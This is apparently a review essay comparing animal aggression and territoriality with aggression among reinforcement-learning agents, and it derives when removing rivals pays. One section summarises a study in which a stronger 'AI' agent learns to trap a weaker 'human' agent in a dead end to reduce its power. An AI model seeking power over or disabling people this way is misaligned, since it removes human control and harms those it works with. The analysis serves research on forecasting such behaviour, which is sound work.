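By the same reasoning, theory predicts that an animal should remove a rival before there is anything to fight over when competitors are few and newcomers do not replace them. *Fighting strategies in two species of fig wasp* (Moore, Obbard and colleagues, 2008) describes fights between males in figs from Brisbane. In a *Philotrypesis* species, only 6 of 36 fights were over an identifiable chance to mate, and the opponents were less evenly matched than random pairs. The researchers conclude that males attack weaker rivals to remove them from future competition. Of the animal cases here, this is perhaps the closest to instrumental aggression in learning agents. The theory also implies that permanent removal is worth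 much less in a game where a new rival soon replaces the old one.

Animals can also end up with exclusive areas without winners driving losers away. In Morrell and Kokko (2005), *Bridging the gap between mechanistic and adaptive explanations of territory formation*, simulated animals spread out from random starting points and fought wherever their areas overlapped. When the cost of fighting was high and animals were few, the best strategy was to avoid any place where a fight had occurred, even after a win, which produced clearly separated territories. These broke down into large, overlapping ranges when the cost was low and density was high. Learning agents that divide a map and rarely fire may likewise be avoiding the cost of fighting, so they might fight more if that cost fell.

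### Permanent removal in the Territory games

The Territory games in *Melting Pot 2.0* make a rival's removal permanent. Five or nine players, depending on the map, claim sections of wall by painting them in their own colour. The paint dries after 25 steps, and each section then has a 1 per cent chance per step of giving its owner a reward. Players can also fire a beam, which removes a player after two hits and frees every section that player had claimed. Two hits on a section of wall destroy it permanently.

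With a discount factor of 0.99, a dry section that its owner never loses has a present value of about 1 unit of reward, and a freshly painted one about 0.78. A player that removes a neighbour and immediately repaints the neighbour's ten sections gains nearly 8 units. An attacker in Gathering gives up apples while it aims, but painted walls keep producing reward while their owner is away. A player that leaves its walls to attack therefore gives up little reward, and the main risk is that someone else takes those walls while it is gone.

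On one map, each player starts in its own room, which makes a peaceful division easy. A player that breaks into the next room destroys some of the walls it could have claimed and leaves its own room unguarded. *Melting Pot 2.0* notes that a single invasion can spread, because each player that leaves its room gives others a reason to invade it. An attack can therefore benefit the first invader but leave the group worse off.

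The suite includes aggressive bots, trained for testing other agents. Their reward came only from the game, with no bonus for firing, but they trained alongside agents that did receive such a bonus. They learned to invade their neighbours' territory and claim their resources. Other bots in the suite claim moderate territories and mostly tolerate their neighbours. The same rules can thus support both behaviours, and training alongside aggressive agents seems to be one way to produce aggression. These bots do not show how much the permanence of removal matters, since that would require training the same agents with several removal times.

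Removing a competitor can also hurt the attacker when the two share a task. In Melting Pot's predator–prey games, a predator can eat another predator, which earns no reward but removes the victim for 200 steps. A predator might do this to keep the prey for itself, but on some maps it takes several predators to block the prey's escape, so the loss of a helper may outweigh the benefit of less competition.

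### Fines for victims and charges for attackers

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Cleanup, a game in which agents can fine each other. Apples grow in a field only if agents leave the field to clean waste from the water supply. Everyone benefits from the cleaning, but each agent gains more by leaving it to others. In the original version, a hit fined the target but did not remove it. In the version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, an agent loses 1 unit of reward for firing, and the target loses 50 and is removed for 25 steps.

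For an agent that cares only about its own apples, the charge of 1 for firing matters much more than the fine of 50. Suppose ten agents share 3 apples per step. If one is absent and the others split its share equally, each gains 3/90 of an apple per step, or about 0.83 over 25 steps. That is less than the charge for firing, even if every shot hits and aiming takes no time. The attack yields a net gain only if the agents share more than 3.6 apples per step or one shot hits two rivals. Removing an agent that cleans would be worse still, because fewer apples would grow.

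The fine is not part of this calculation because the attacker receives none of it. It can still affect later behaviour if victims learn to stay away from agents that fire, much as the losers on uniform food learned to run far. Some agents in Gao and Ventresca's version of Harvest learned to fire often even though firing carried the same charge of 1.

Fining a rival directly benefits an attacker that dislikes being behind. Hughes and colleagues trained some agents with a form of envy that reduced their reward when others had recently earned more. With five agents and the strength of envy that worked best, the penalty was 1.25 units for each unit by which a rival was ahead. Fining a rival 10 units, if it was at least that far ahead, would therefore reduce the envious agent's penalty by 12.5 units at that moment. Such an attack is not instrumental aggression in the strict sense, because the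 rival's loss is part of the attacker's reward.

The envious agents learned to punish those that exploited the group. In a game where apples grow back more slowly as agents deplete them, one envious agent among five considerably improved the group's harvest. In Cleanup, envy did not increase cooperation, but a kind of guilt, a penalty for earning more than others, helped without any agent having to fire.

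### Costs that these games leave out

An animal that wins a fight may come away injured and do worse in the next one. None of these games gives the attacker a comparable risk from its own attack, and a charge of 1 per shot is a poor substitute. We can add such a risk to the simple condition for two agents with scarce apples. Suppose an attack removes the rival with probability p, but removes the attacker instead with probability q, for the same N steps. If the attack takes k steps, it pays when

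(p − q)N > k

With p = 0.5, N = 25 and k = 5, attacking stops being worthwhile once q reaches 0.3. If q is as large as p, no removal is long enough to make the attack worthwhile. By contrast, a long enough removal can always outweigh a fixed charge, unless the agent discounts later rewards.

The rules of Gathering, Territory and Cleanup also don't include lasting retaliation, although agents might learn it. Melting Pot has a separate game based on Chicken, a close relative of Hawk-Dove. Two doves get 3 each, two hawks get nothing, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2. Some of the test bots in this game play dove until their partner plays hawk once, then play hawk for the rest of the episode.

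Trained players in the two-player version usually meet more than 50 times per episode. Over 50 meetings, always playing dove against such a bot earns 150, while playing hawk at the first meeting and dove afterwards earns 5 + 49 × 2, or 103. The attack gains 2 units and then loses 1 at every later meeting, so it is worthwhile only if at most one more meeting follows. A victim can deter an attack in this way only if it remembers the attack and is still in the game. Permanent removal in Territory prevents the victim from retaliating, so only the remaining players could punish the attacker.

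## What happens when competitors are unequal?

A victim can deter an attacker by threatening to retaliate only if it is strong enough to carry out the threat. Most of the models so far leave this out because they assume both opponents have the same chance of winning. Real opponents usually differ in size, skill or number of allies. If both sides can see who is stronger, they should fight each other less often. But the stronger side can remove the weaker one at little risk, which can make one-sided attacks more attractive.

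### Judging an opponent's strength

In 1974, the biologist Geoffrey Parker argued that animals should compare their own fighting ability with their opponent's, and that the likely loser should withdraw. A small change to the Hawk-Dove game shows why. Suppose an animal wins a fight with probability w. The winner gets a resource worth V, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C. Against an opponent that is sure to fight, the animal expects

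wV − (1 − w)C

if it fights and nothing if it gives way. It should therefore fight only if w is greater than C/(V + C).

With the earlier values of 4 for V and 10 for C, this threshold is about 0.71. Two equal opponents each have a 0.5 chance of winning, so neither should take on a rival that is sure to fight. If one opponent instead has a 0.8 chance, its expected gain from a fight is 1.2, while the other's expected loss is 7.2. The weaker animal should give way, and the stronger one gets the resource without a fight.

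This only works when injury is serious relative to the value of the resource. If V is 10 and C is 4, the threshold falls to 0.29, and an animal that would lose seven fights out of ten should still fight.

Both sides also need some way to tell who is stronger. Animals can often judge by size. In Gathering, the coloured squares that an agent sees don't show how well its rival aims. An agent that always trains with the same rival could still learn this from experience, but one that meets many different rivals could not.

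### Why owners usually win

Opponents can also settle a conflict by a difference other than strength. In species from sea urchins to mammals, the animal that arrived first usually keeps the resource, according to *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006). Parker's explanation was that strong animals accumulate as owners, so any owner an intruder meets is probably a good fighter.

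Maynard Smith and Parker showed in 1976 that ownership could settle contests even without this connection. In their "bourgeois" strategy, an animal fights when it is the owner and gives way when it is the intruder. Suppose V is 4, C is 10 and each animal is the owner half the time. If every animal follows this rule, each earns an average of 2 per meeting and none is injured. A newcomer that always fights would earn only 0.5, and one that never fights would earn 1, so both would do worse than the rest.

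The opposite rule, in which owners always leave and intruders always take over, is just as stable in this game. Yet Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species that seemed to follow it, a social spider and a captive fish called the goldeye. The payoffs don't favour the owner, and the labels "owner" and "intruder" work like the random labels in the simulation by Hinsch and colleagues.

Grafen's argument about "desperados" makes respect for owners even harder to explain. An intruder that cannot breed without a territory, and is unlikely to find an empty one, has very little to lose, so it should ignore ownership and fight. But the owner also has more to fight for, because losing its territory would put it in the intruder's position.

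Kokko and colleagues tried to solve this problem by letting the value of a territory and the loss from a fight depend on how the whole population behaves. Their model contains owners, which produce one offspring per unit of time, and "floaters", which have no territory and cannot breed. Floaters visit occupied territories at a set rate, and a fight starts if both the floater and the owner are willing. Each has an even chance of winning, and the loser may die. When an owner dies, the nearest floater takes its place, so a floater can get a territory by fighting or by waiting.

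Their equations show how much the value of waiting can change. In one of their cases, floaters visit ten territories per unit of time, the loser dies in half of all fights, and owners and floaters both die from other causes at a rate of 0.5.

| | No floater challenges owners | All floaters challenge owners |
|---|---|---|
| Floaters per territory | 1 | 0.09 |
| Rate at which a waiting floater finds an empty territory | 0.5 | 8 |
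| Chance that it finds one before it dies | 50% | 94% |

Fighting kills so many floaters, and some owners, that a floater that waits soon finds a vacancy. So the more other floaters fight, the better it is to wait. But when many floaters have died, few remain to challenge a territory, so it is worth more and its owner has more reason to defend it.

This difference between owners and floaters makes respect for ownership likely to evolve. Kokko and colleagues started populations with everyone always fighting and tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, danger and visiting rates. In 592 cases, floaters evolved to respect owners at least some of the time. In 398, everyone went on fighting, and in only 10 did intruders always win. In those 10, the background death rate of owners was on average 44 times that of floaters.

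Differences in strength had a surprisingly small effect. In one example without such differences, floaters challenged owners in about 40 per cent of encounters. When half of all animals were born strong and always beat weak ones, the rate fell to about 23 per cent. In that case, 94 per cent of owners were strong, compared with 48 per cent of floaters.

Grafen's argument applies to the populations that went on fighting. Respect for ownership fails to evolve when floaters die young, owners live long and floaters rarely come across another territory, and it tends to fail when fights are not very dangerous. Fights in the apple games are not very dangerous, because a removed agent returns unharmed, so this model gives little reason to expect that learning agents will respect each other's territories. The only armed agent among twelve did hold a territory, but the others had no beam to challenge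 it with.

Respect for ownership is also easy to miss in the data. Kokko and colleagues describe a cichlid fish study that excluded all cases in which the intruder retreated without a fight. These cases made up 95 per cent of the total. A count of beam hits has the same weakness, because it can't record attacks that an agent has learned not to attempt.

### When removing a rival becomes cheap

In the Hawk-Dove game, a weak animal that gives way is safe, because the stronger one has what it wants and no reason to do more. In many real conflicts, though, the loser comes back, and the winner has to chase it off again.

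Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit each time it chases a rival away, and each chase keeps the rival away for ten days. The attacker loses about 36 units a year by chasing, so killing the rival is better if the expected loss from doing so is less than 36. Between equal opponents it rarely is, because the attacker is as likely to die as the victim. A much stronger attacker may lose almost nothing. A large difference in strength can therefore lead the stronger side to kill a rival it would otherwise keep chasing away, even though the two never really fight.

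The same is true of the beam. By the earlier condition, an attack is worthwhile when (p − q)N > k. Suppose a removal lasts 25 steps (N) and an attack takes 5 (k). If an attack is as likely to remove the attacker (q) as the rival (p), neither agent gains by attacking. If one agent becomes a better shot, so that p is 0.5 and q is 0.1 for its attacks, each attack takes 5 steps and gains it an average of 10 steps alone. The weaker agent then has even less reason to attack than before, but not attacking doesn't protect it from the stronger one.

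So inequality should lead to fewer fights in which both sides take part, but it may lead to more removals. The fig wasps that seemed to pick out weaker males fit this prediction. Chimpanzees provide a more detailed test.

### Group attacks by chimpanzees

Chimpanzee communities defend territories, but their members split into parties that change in size during the day, so a large party of males sometimes meets a lone neighbour. *Chimpanzee Raiding*, a review of research on such attacks, describes how several males hold the victim down while others injure it. According to the "imbalance of power" hypothesis, chimpanzees kill neighbours mainly because the attackers face so little risk, and the size of the benefit matters less.

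A made-up example shows how attacking in a group can reduce each male's expected loss. Suppose each male gains 1 unit from a neighbour's death and loses 20 if he is injured. A male that attacks alone and is injured half the time loses an average of 10 units from injury, which outweighs his gain. If eight males attack together and the victim injures one of them in every tenth attack, each male's risk is 1 in 80 and his expected loss is 0.25 units. He still gains 1 unit, so the attack is now worthwhile.

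The largest comparison, *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014), covers 152 observed, inferred or suspected killings from 18 chimpanzee communities studied for a combined 426 years. Of the 99 observed or inferred killings, 62 were between communities. Males made up 92 per cent of the attackers. In the 30 killings between communities with known numbers on both sides, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by a median of eight to one. The ratio ranged from even to 32 to one.

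These odds come only from attacks that ended in a death. To test whether chimpanzees choose their victims by the odds, we also need to know what they do when the odds are worse. *Chimpanzee Raiding* reports that a raiding party usually retreats when it meets two or more males, and that attackers may break off when they hear the victim's companions nearby. In the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast, only 0.4 per cent of encounters between communities involved lethal aggression. There are no reports of major injuries to an attacking party. This is fairly good evidence for the hypothesis, although very small parties at Taï have sometimes taken on larger groups, perhaps to gain or keep access to fertile females.

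The attacks have drawbacks for the attackers even when the risk of injury is low. Most happen on patrols along the border, and Watts and Mitani point out in *Boundary Patrols and Intergroup Encounters in Wild Chimpanzees* that patrols take time and energy that males could use for other things. They also mention a possible collective action problem, since a male who stays at home may share in the benefits.

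Wilson and colleagues found more killings in chimpanzee communities with more males and higher population density. Their best model used only these two variables. It had 6.8 times as much support as the model based on human interference, such as feeding or forest clearance, which some anthropologists consider the cause of the killings. The effect of density remained when they excluded the Ngogo community in Uganda, which had an unusually high number of killings, but the effect of male numbers did not.

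Chimpanzees kill more often at higher population densities, which fits poorly with a forecast based on scarcity, because Wilson and colleagues treat high density as a sign of plentiful food. Ngogo lies in a productive forest and its chimpanzees are well fed, yet it had the highest rate of killing. This suggests that the chance to attack at little risk can matter more than hunger. It doesn't show that plentiful food causes attacks, because dense populations also meet their neighbours more often.

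### What the attackers gained

Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, measured what the Ngogo chimpanzees gained by killing chimpanzees from neighbouring groups. Between 1998 and 2008, they killed 21 neighbours, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they took over 6.4 square kilometres of that area, enlarging their territory by 22 per cent.

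Females gave birth to 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. Part of this increase could come from changes in the number and ages of females, but a female's estimated chance of giving birth in a given year still rose by a factor of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 4.0. The risk that an infant would die before age three fell from 41 to 8 per cent. At the rates after the expansion, a female that lived to 50 would raise 7.4 offspring to age three, compared with 2.2 at the earlier rates.

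The attackers benefited too, because males of the group had fathered all the Ngogo infants. Wood and colleagues also checked whether the forest had become richer, and found no increase in the proportion of trees bearing fruit. But the study compares only one community before and after one expansion. A 22 per cent increase in territory also seems small for such a large change in births and survival. Some of the improvement in survival may have come from removing rivals rather than gaining territory, since the weakened neighbours could kill fewer Ngogo infants.

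By 2018 the Ngogo chimpanzee community had split into two groups with separate territories. Such splits are extremely rare, and this one let researchers see which side would attack. The Central group had 107 members and the Western group had 83, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). If group size determined which side attacked, the Central group should have been the aggressor.

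The Western group made the lethal attacks. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers observed or inferred attacks on seven adult males and 17 infants of the Central group. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* reports that another 14 adolescent or adult Central males disappeared without signs of illness, so the real toll may be higher. Four more killings in 2025 and 2026 raised the confirmed number to 28, according to Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree*.

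Arizona State University's *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026) describes the Western group as more cohesive than the Central group. The Western group's attacks reversed its disadvantage in numbers and pushed the Central group out of much of the territory the two had shared. But when the two sides first clashed, in June 2015, a Western party ran away and the Central chimpanzees chased it.

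This is probably because the numbers present at an attack matter more than the size of the whole group. In killings at Ngogo, 10 to 20 chimpanzees often attack a single neighbour they have isolated, according to the primatologist John Mitani in Popular Science's *Chimpanzees’ brutal battle for territory leads to a baby boom*. A group of 83 that sends ten members against one outnumbers its victim ten to one, even though the rival group is larger. A forecaster would therefore need to know how often a competitor is alone within reach of several others, because total numbers can be misleading.

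The split also suggests that low risk to attackers does not fully explain the violence. The chimpanzees had been able to isolate each other for two decades without this kind of violence. Aaron Sandel, who led the study, suspects that the community's unusual size, competition over food and mates, changes in the leading males and the deaths of males who had connected the two sides all contributed to the split.

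### A strong learner and a frozen one

The chimpanzees differed in numbers, whereas the two simulated agents in Harris and Suo's *Instrumental convergence* (2022) differed in their ability to learn. Some positions are useful for almost any goal, so the researchers wanted to know whether two agents with unrelated goals would still come into conflict.

The researchers called the weaker agent Agent H, for human, and the stronger one Agent A, for AI. Both moved through a maze with 31 open squares. At the start, they gave each agent a random goal by assigning a reward between 0 and 1 to every possible combination of the two agents' positions. They drew the two sets of rewards independently, so Agent H's goal contained no information about Agent A's.

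Agent H learned first, while Agent A moved at random as part of the environment. The researchers then froze Agent H's policy, and Agent A learned the best policy against it. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and calculated each agent's expected reward from every starting position.

They called the average over all these goals POWER, in capital letters, following a definition that the AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues had proposed for a single agent. For Agent H in state s, it is

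POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward it receives in s, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward from the agent's starting square. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the remaining total into a weighted average per step, so an agent that received the maximum reward of 1 at every later step would have a POWER of 1. Agent A's POWER is defined in the same way, using its own rewards and policy.

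When both agents had a short planning horizon (a discount factor of 0.1), each had more POWER at a junction, where it could choose between several directions. But Agent H had less POWER when Agent A was at a junction. In one example, Agent H stayed on the same square, and its POWER was 0.680 with Agent A in a corridor and 0.653 with Agent A at a junction. Agent A's POWER hardly depended on where Agent H was.

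Harris and Suo then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states. A negative correlation means that states good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They did this once with agents that could pass through each other, and once with a rule that no two agents could occupy the same square.

| | Discount factor 0.1 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a square | −0.54 | −0.32 |
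| Agents cannot share a square | −0.45 | −0.45 |

All four values are negative, although the agents' goals were unrelated. Agent A's movements changed which rewards Agent H could reach, and Agent H had learned its policy when Agent A was still moving at random. Negative values can therefore arise without a contest over a scarce resource such as apples.

A longer planning horizon did not always make the conflict stronger. When the agents could pass through each other, the correlation was weaker at a discount factor of 0.99 than at 0.1. But the horizon did change the effect of letting the agents block each other. With a short horizon, blocking slightly weakened the conflict, because both agents had less POWER when they were next to each other and so did better to keep apart. With a long horizon, blocking strengthened the conflict, because Agent A could use it against Agent H.

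Agent A did so by blocking a corridor. The maze had a dead end in its upper right corner, and Agent A's POWER was highest when Agent H was inside it and Agent A was two steps away from closing it off. Agent H's POWER was low then. Trapping a rival this way disables it, and Agent A received no reward for the blocking itself. Presumably Agent A gained because a trapped Agent H could no longer move to positions that were bad for Agent A's goal.

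Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly as they raised the discount factor above 0.9. A simple calculation shows why the discount factor matters so much. Suppose Agent A gives up an amount g of reward per step for two steps to reach the blocking position, and then gains b per step for good. Blocking pays if

b/g > (1 − γ²)/γ²

At a discount factor of 0.1, the gain per step would have to be 99 times the loss for blocking to be the best policy. At 0.9 it has to be about a quarter of the loss, and at 0.99 only a fiftieth. If the gain is a fifth of the loss, the best policy switches to blocking at a discount factor of about 0.91.

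For a single goal, such a switch is sudden. POWER averages over many goals with different gains and losses, which should make the change more gradual, so it is not obvious why it looked abrupt. Harris and Suo mention the abrupt change only as an informal observation and don't give measurements between 0.1 and 0.99. Their observation is a good reason to test intermediate discount factors, but not enough to set a threshold for other environments.

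The study also differs from the apple games in ways that limit what we can learn from it about attacks. Both agents had full information about the maze and each other's position, and the researchers picked the few mazes by hand. The numbers are calculated values of positions, so they show that Agent A would benefit on average from being able to trap Agent H, but not how often an agent with a particular goal would trap it. Turner later became sceptical of this kind of result. In a 2023 note on *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a post about optimal policies, Turner called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals.

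The most important limitation is probably that Agent H doesn't keep learning. It learned its routes when Agent A was harmless, so it still enters the dead end even when Agent A is close enough to shut it in. An opponent that kept learning might stay out of the dead end, which would cut it off from part of the maze but prevent Agent A from trapping it there. Animals can similarly reduce their disadvantage by staying together. Wilson and colleagues suggest that western chimpanzees and bonobos face a lower risk of lethal attack because local conditions allow them to be more gregarious, so a raiding party is less likely to find one of them alone.

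## Do more capable agents attack more?

In the maze, the stronger agent had an advantage partly because the weaker one had stopped learning. In Gathering, both agents kept learning. Leibo and colleagues changed the agents instead of the environment, varying the discount factor, the size of the neural network, and the number of past steps that an agent stored and learned from. They made the same changes in a second game, Wolfpack, where one of the three had the opposite effect.

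### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The idea is that a lone wolf might lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can protect it. The agents found two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they met first and hunted together, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

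In Wolfpack, the selfish alternative is to capture the prey alone, which deprives the other wolf of a reward but does not disable it. Wolfpack therefore measures selfishness more than aggression.

| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of experience (1,000,000 steps instead of 100,000) | Less | Less |
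| Larger network | More | Fewer |

Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of network size by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack, it must aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler, because a wolf that hunts with a partner must also take account of where the partner is. A larger network helps agents learn the more complex behaviour, which is attacking in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack.

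This result usefully corrects the idea that more capable agents always behave better, or always behave worse, but the explanation came afterwards. Leibo and colleagues did not separately measure how difficult each behaviour was to learn. One could measure this by finding the smallest network that can learn each behaviour when directly rewarded for it, and then use the measurements to predict the effect of network size in a new game. The prediction is not always obvious, because in the commons game, for example, eating the last apple in a patch is easier than either leaving it or shooting a rival, so a larger network might help with both restraint and attack.

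The effect of the discount factor is easier to explain in Gathering than in Wolfpack. Removing a rival brings apples only later, so an agent that values later apples more has more reason to do it. In Wolfpack, patient wolves hunted alone more, although the same reasoning predicts that they would hunt together more, since waiting for a partner also delays a reward in order to increase it. Leibo and colleagues offer an explanation only for Gathering. Patience probably affects learning in some way that this account leaves out.

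### How patience and accuracy change the calculation

The earlier condition for two agents with scarce apples was pN > k, where p is the probability that an attack succeeds, N is the removal time and k is the number of steps an attack takes. That condition did not include discounting. We now add discounting, again as a simplified calculation made for this comparison.

Suppose the flow of apples, L, is below m, the most that one agent can collect per step. An attacker gives up L/2 apples at each of the first k steps. At the start of the attack, those apples are worth

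L/2 × (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

If the attack succeeds, the attacker gains L/2 at each of the next N steps. This gain starts k steps later, so it is worth

L/2 × γᵏ(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

Attacking pays if p times the second amount exceeds the first, or

p > (1 − γᵏ)/(γᵏ(1 − γᴺ))

The density of apples still cancels out, and as γ approaches 1 the condition becomes p > k/N, as before. The table gives the required success probability for an attack that takes five steps.

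| Discount factor | Removal for 25 steps | Permanent removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.20 | 0.005 |

If a successful attack removes a competitor for 25 steps, an agent with a discount factor below about 0.87 gains nothing from attacking, even if it never misses. At 0.9, attacking is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least three times out of four, and at 0.99 the required success rate falls to 23 per cent. An agent that succeeds half the time should start to attack once its discount factor passes about 0.93. Removal time also matters more to patient agents. Making removal permanent changes little at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.99 it cuts the required success rate to 5 per cent.

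An attack's speed matters as much as its accuracy. With a discount factor of 0.9 and removals that last 25 steps, an attack that takes ten steps is never worthwhile, even if it always succeeds, while one that takes two steps is worthwhile if it succeeds just over a quarter of the time.

A small improvement in the success rate of attacks can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose the apples arrive at 0.2 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. If the success rate rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the net value of an attack rises from about −0.03 apples to +0.03. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest estimated value will then switch from never attacking to always attacking.

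The threshold should be less sharp in real training. An agent's chance of success depends on where its rival is standing, so some attacks become worthwhile before others, and an agent can easily misjudge a difference of 0.03 apples. But once an agent begins to attack, it gets more practice, which raises p, lowers k and makes further attacks worthwhile. A developer who tests an agent just below the threshold could see almost no attacks, and then many from a slightly better version.

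### Abundance depends on how fast agents harvest

Neither patience nor accuracy helps when removing a rival frees nothing that the attacker can use. If L is between m and 2m, a lone agent gains only m − L/2 per step, and attacking pays if

p × γᵏ(1 − γᴺ) × (m − L/2) > (1 − γᵏ) × L/2

In the earlier example, m was 0.2 apples per step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and removals of 25 steps, an agent that succeeds half the time should attack up to a flow of about 0.27 apples per step. For an agent that always succeeds, the limit is only about 0.32. At flows of 0.4 or more, the left side is zero or negative for any p and γ, so no agent should attack. This agrees with Experiment 3 of Leibo and colleagues, in which even the more patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant.

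But a more capable agent may also collect apples faster, which raises m. At a flow of 0.4 apples per step, two agents that can each collect 0.2 have no reason to fight. If both learn to collect 0.4, either could take the whole supply, so apples become scarce even though the flow hasn't changed. A forecast that a resource is abundant should therefore include how fast the agents can use it, and someone should check that rate again after further training.

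### Rivals also learn to escape

The larger store of experience probably reduced firing in Gathering because it helped agents dodge more than it helped them aim. In the condition above, a rival lowers p by dodging well and raises k by keeping its distance. With a discount factor of 0.99, an attacker whose success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 no longer gains by attacking. When both agents improve, the effect on attacks depends on which improves faster.

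*The Cell Must Go On* (2025) provides some evidence from a version of the game Agar.io, in which cells eat pellets and can swallow smaller cells. The study placed learning agents in an arena with one of two programmed opponents. One only collected pellets, and the other preferred to swallow anything smaller than itself. An agent trained with PPO learned to avoid the aggressive opponent while still collecting many pellets. An agent trained with soft actor-critic, another widely used method, did badly, and the aggressive opponent often swallowed it quickly.

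The PPO agent may also have missed opportunities to eliminate the peaceful opponent, even though swallowing a rival in Agar.io immediately makes a cell larger. The beam in Gathering has no such immediate benefit. An agent that is good at surviving isn't necessarily good at attacking. But the opponents were fixed programs, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the hunter also kept learning.

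Bejjani and colleagues evolved some populations of agents that could see and others that could not. In their largest world, sighted agents attacked on 1.5 per cent of steps and blind agents on 6.5 per cent. Sighted agents killed about 0.73 others per attack, compared with 0.24 for blind agents. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 0.011 kills per agent per step with sight and 0.016 without it. So the sighted agents were more accurate but attacked much less often, and they seem to have killed somewhat fewer others overall.

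This is consistent with the attack condition, which concerns whether a particular attack is worthwhile. A blind agent attacks without knowing whether anyone is in range, while a sighted one can avoid attacking when no one is. Sight also helps agents find food and perhaps avoid each other. But agents that saw only the squares next to them behaved much like blind ones.

The pattern was less clear in smaller worlds, where blind populations sometimes killed at least as many agents per attack as sighted ones. Even in large worlds, some high rates seemed to come from blind agents crowding together. Bejjani and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' networks, but only in a foraging test without attacks, so their experiment does not check the result from Gathering.

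### When the threat of revenge deters an attack

An agent that looks further ahead could also foresee that its victim will return and shoot back. Whether an attack is still worthwhile then depends on how scarce the apples are.

Suppose every attack, successful or not, leads to exactly one attack in return. As before, m is 0.2, a removal lasts 25 steps, an attack takes 5, and half of all attacks succeed. At a flow of 0.2 apples per step and without discounting, the first attack gains the attacker an average of 0.75 apples. When its rival retaliates, the attacker loses an average of 1.25 apples from being removed, but collects an extra 0.5 while the rival is aiming. The net loss of 0.75 cancels the gain. Since the retaliation comes later, discounting reduces this loss more than it reduces the gain. An agent that would attack if its rival never retaliated, which here requires a discount factor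 above about 0.93, should therefore still attack.

At a flow of 0.24, however, the agent gains only 0.40 apples from the first attack and loses 1.10 to the revenge. It ends up 0.70 worse off, so it should leave its rival alone.

| Flow (apples per step) | Gain from the attack | Loss from one revenge attack | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.70 |
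| 0.28 | 0.05 | 1.45 | −1.40 |

This is because peace does not increase the total number of apples collected when one agent can collect them all. When apples are more plentiful, fighting wastes some of them, so both agents have something to lose. Foreseeing revenge should therefore restrain agents most under moderate scarcity and do little under severe scarcity. This calculation suggests that making agents better at predicting each other would do little to prevent fights over a resource that one of them could use up alone.

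The original Gathering agents could hardly have learned this kind of restraint, because they chose each action from the current view alone and had no memory of who had fired at them earlier.

### Agents that influence how their rivals learn

Researchers have studied reciprocity mainly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which two cooperating players each get 1 per round and two defectors each get 0. A lone defector gets 2 and its victim loses 1. Independent learners usually end up defecting.

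*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how a 2018 method called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) changed this result. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to do better against its opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent adjusts its policy to do better after the opponent has also taken a learning step, and accounts for how its own behaviour affects that step. To the researchers' surprise, LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and defects only in response to defection.

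Meulemans and colleagues found that this cooperation grows out of extortion. An agent that can influence an ordinary learner's training learns to reward it just enough to keep it cooperating, while defecting often enough to take the larger share. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both end up cooperating. In training, this happened only when the group also included ordinary learners. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other.

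More foresight did not always help either. LOLA agents cooperated when they considered only a few of their opponent's future learning steps, but when they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both did worse. So cooperation need not increase steadily with capability, even if we measure capability by how well an agent anticipates its rival's learning.

The same study tests attacks more directly in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup with a river to clean. Either player can zap the other, freezing it for a number of steps so that it can't harvest or clean. This disables a competitor much as the beam in Gathering does.

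Learning-aware agents shaped ordinary learners to zap less and to do more than their share of the cleaning. When the learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group and then played each other, they zapped even less and shared the cleaning more fairly. They also earned higher rewards than agents trained with earlier methods. This is good evidence that learning-aware agents can restrain each other's attacks, at least in this game. CleanUp-lite favours restraint, though, because a frozen rival can't clean the river. In Gathering, rivals do nothing useful for the attacker, so we can't assume that the same method would reduce firing there.

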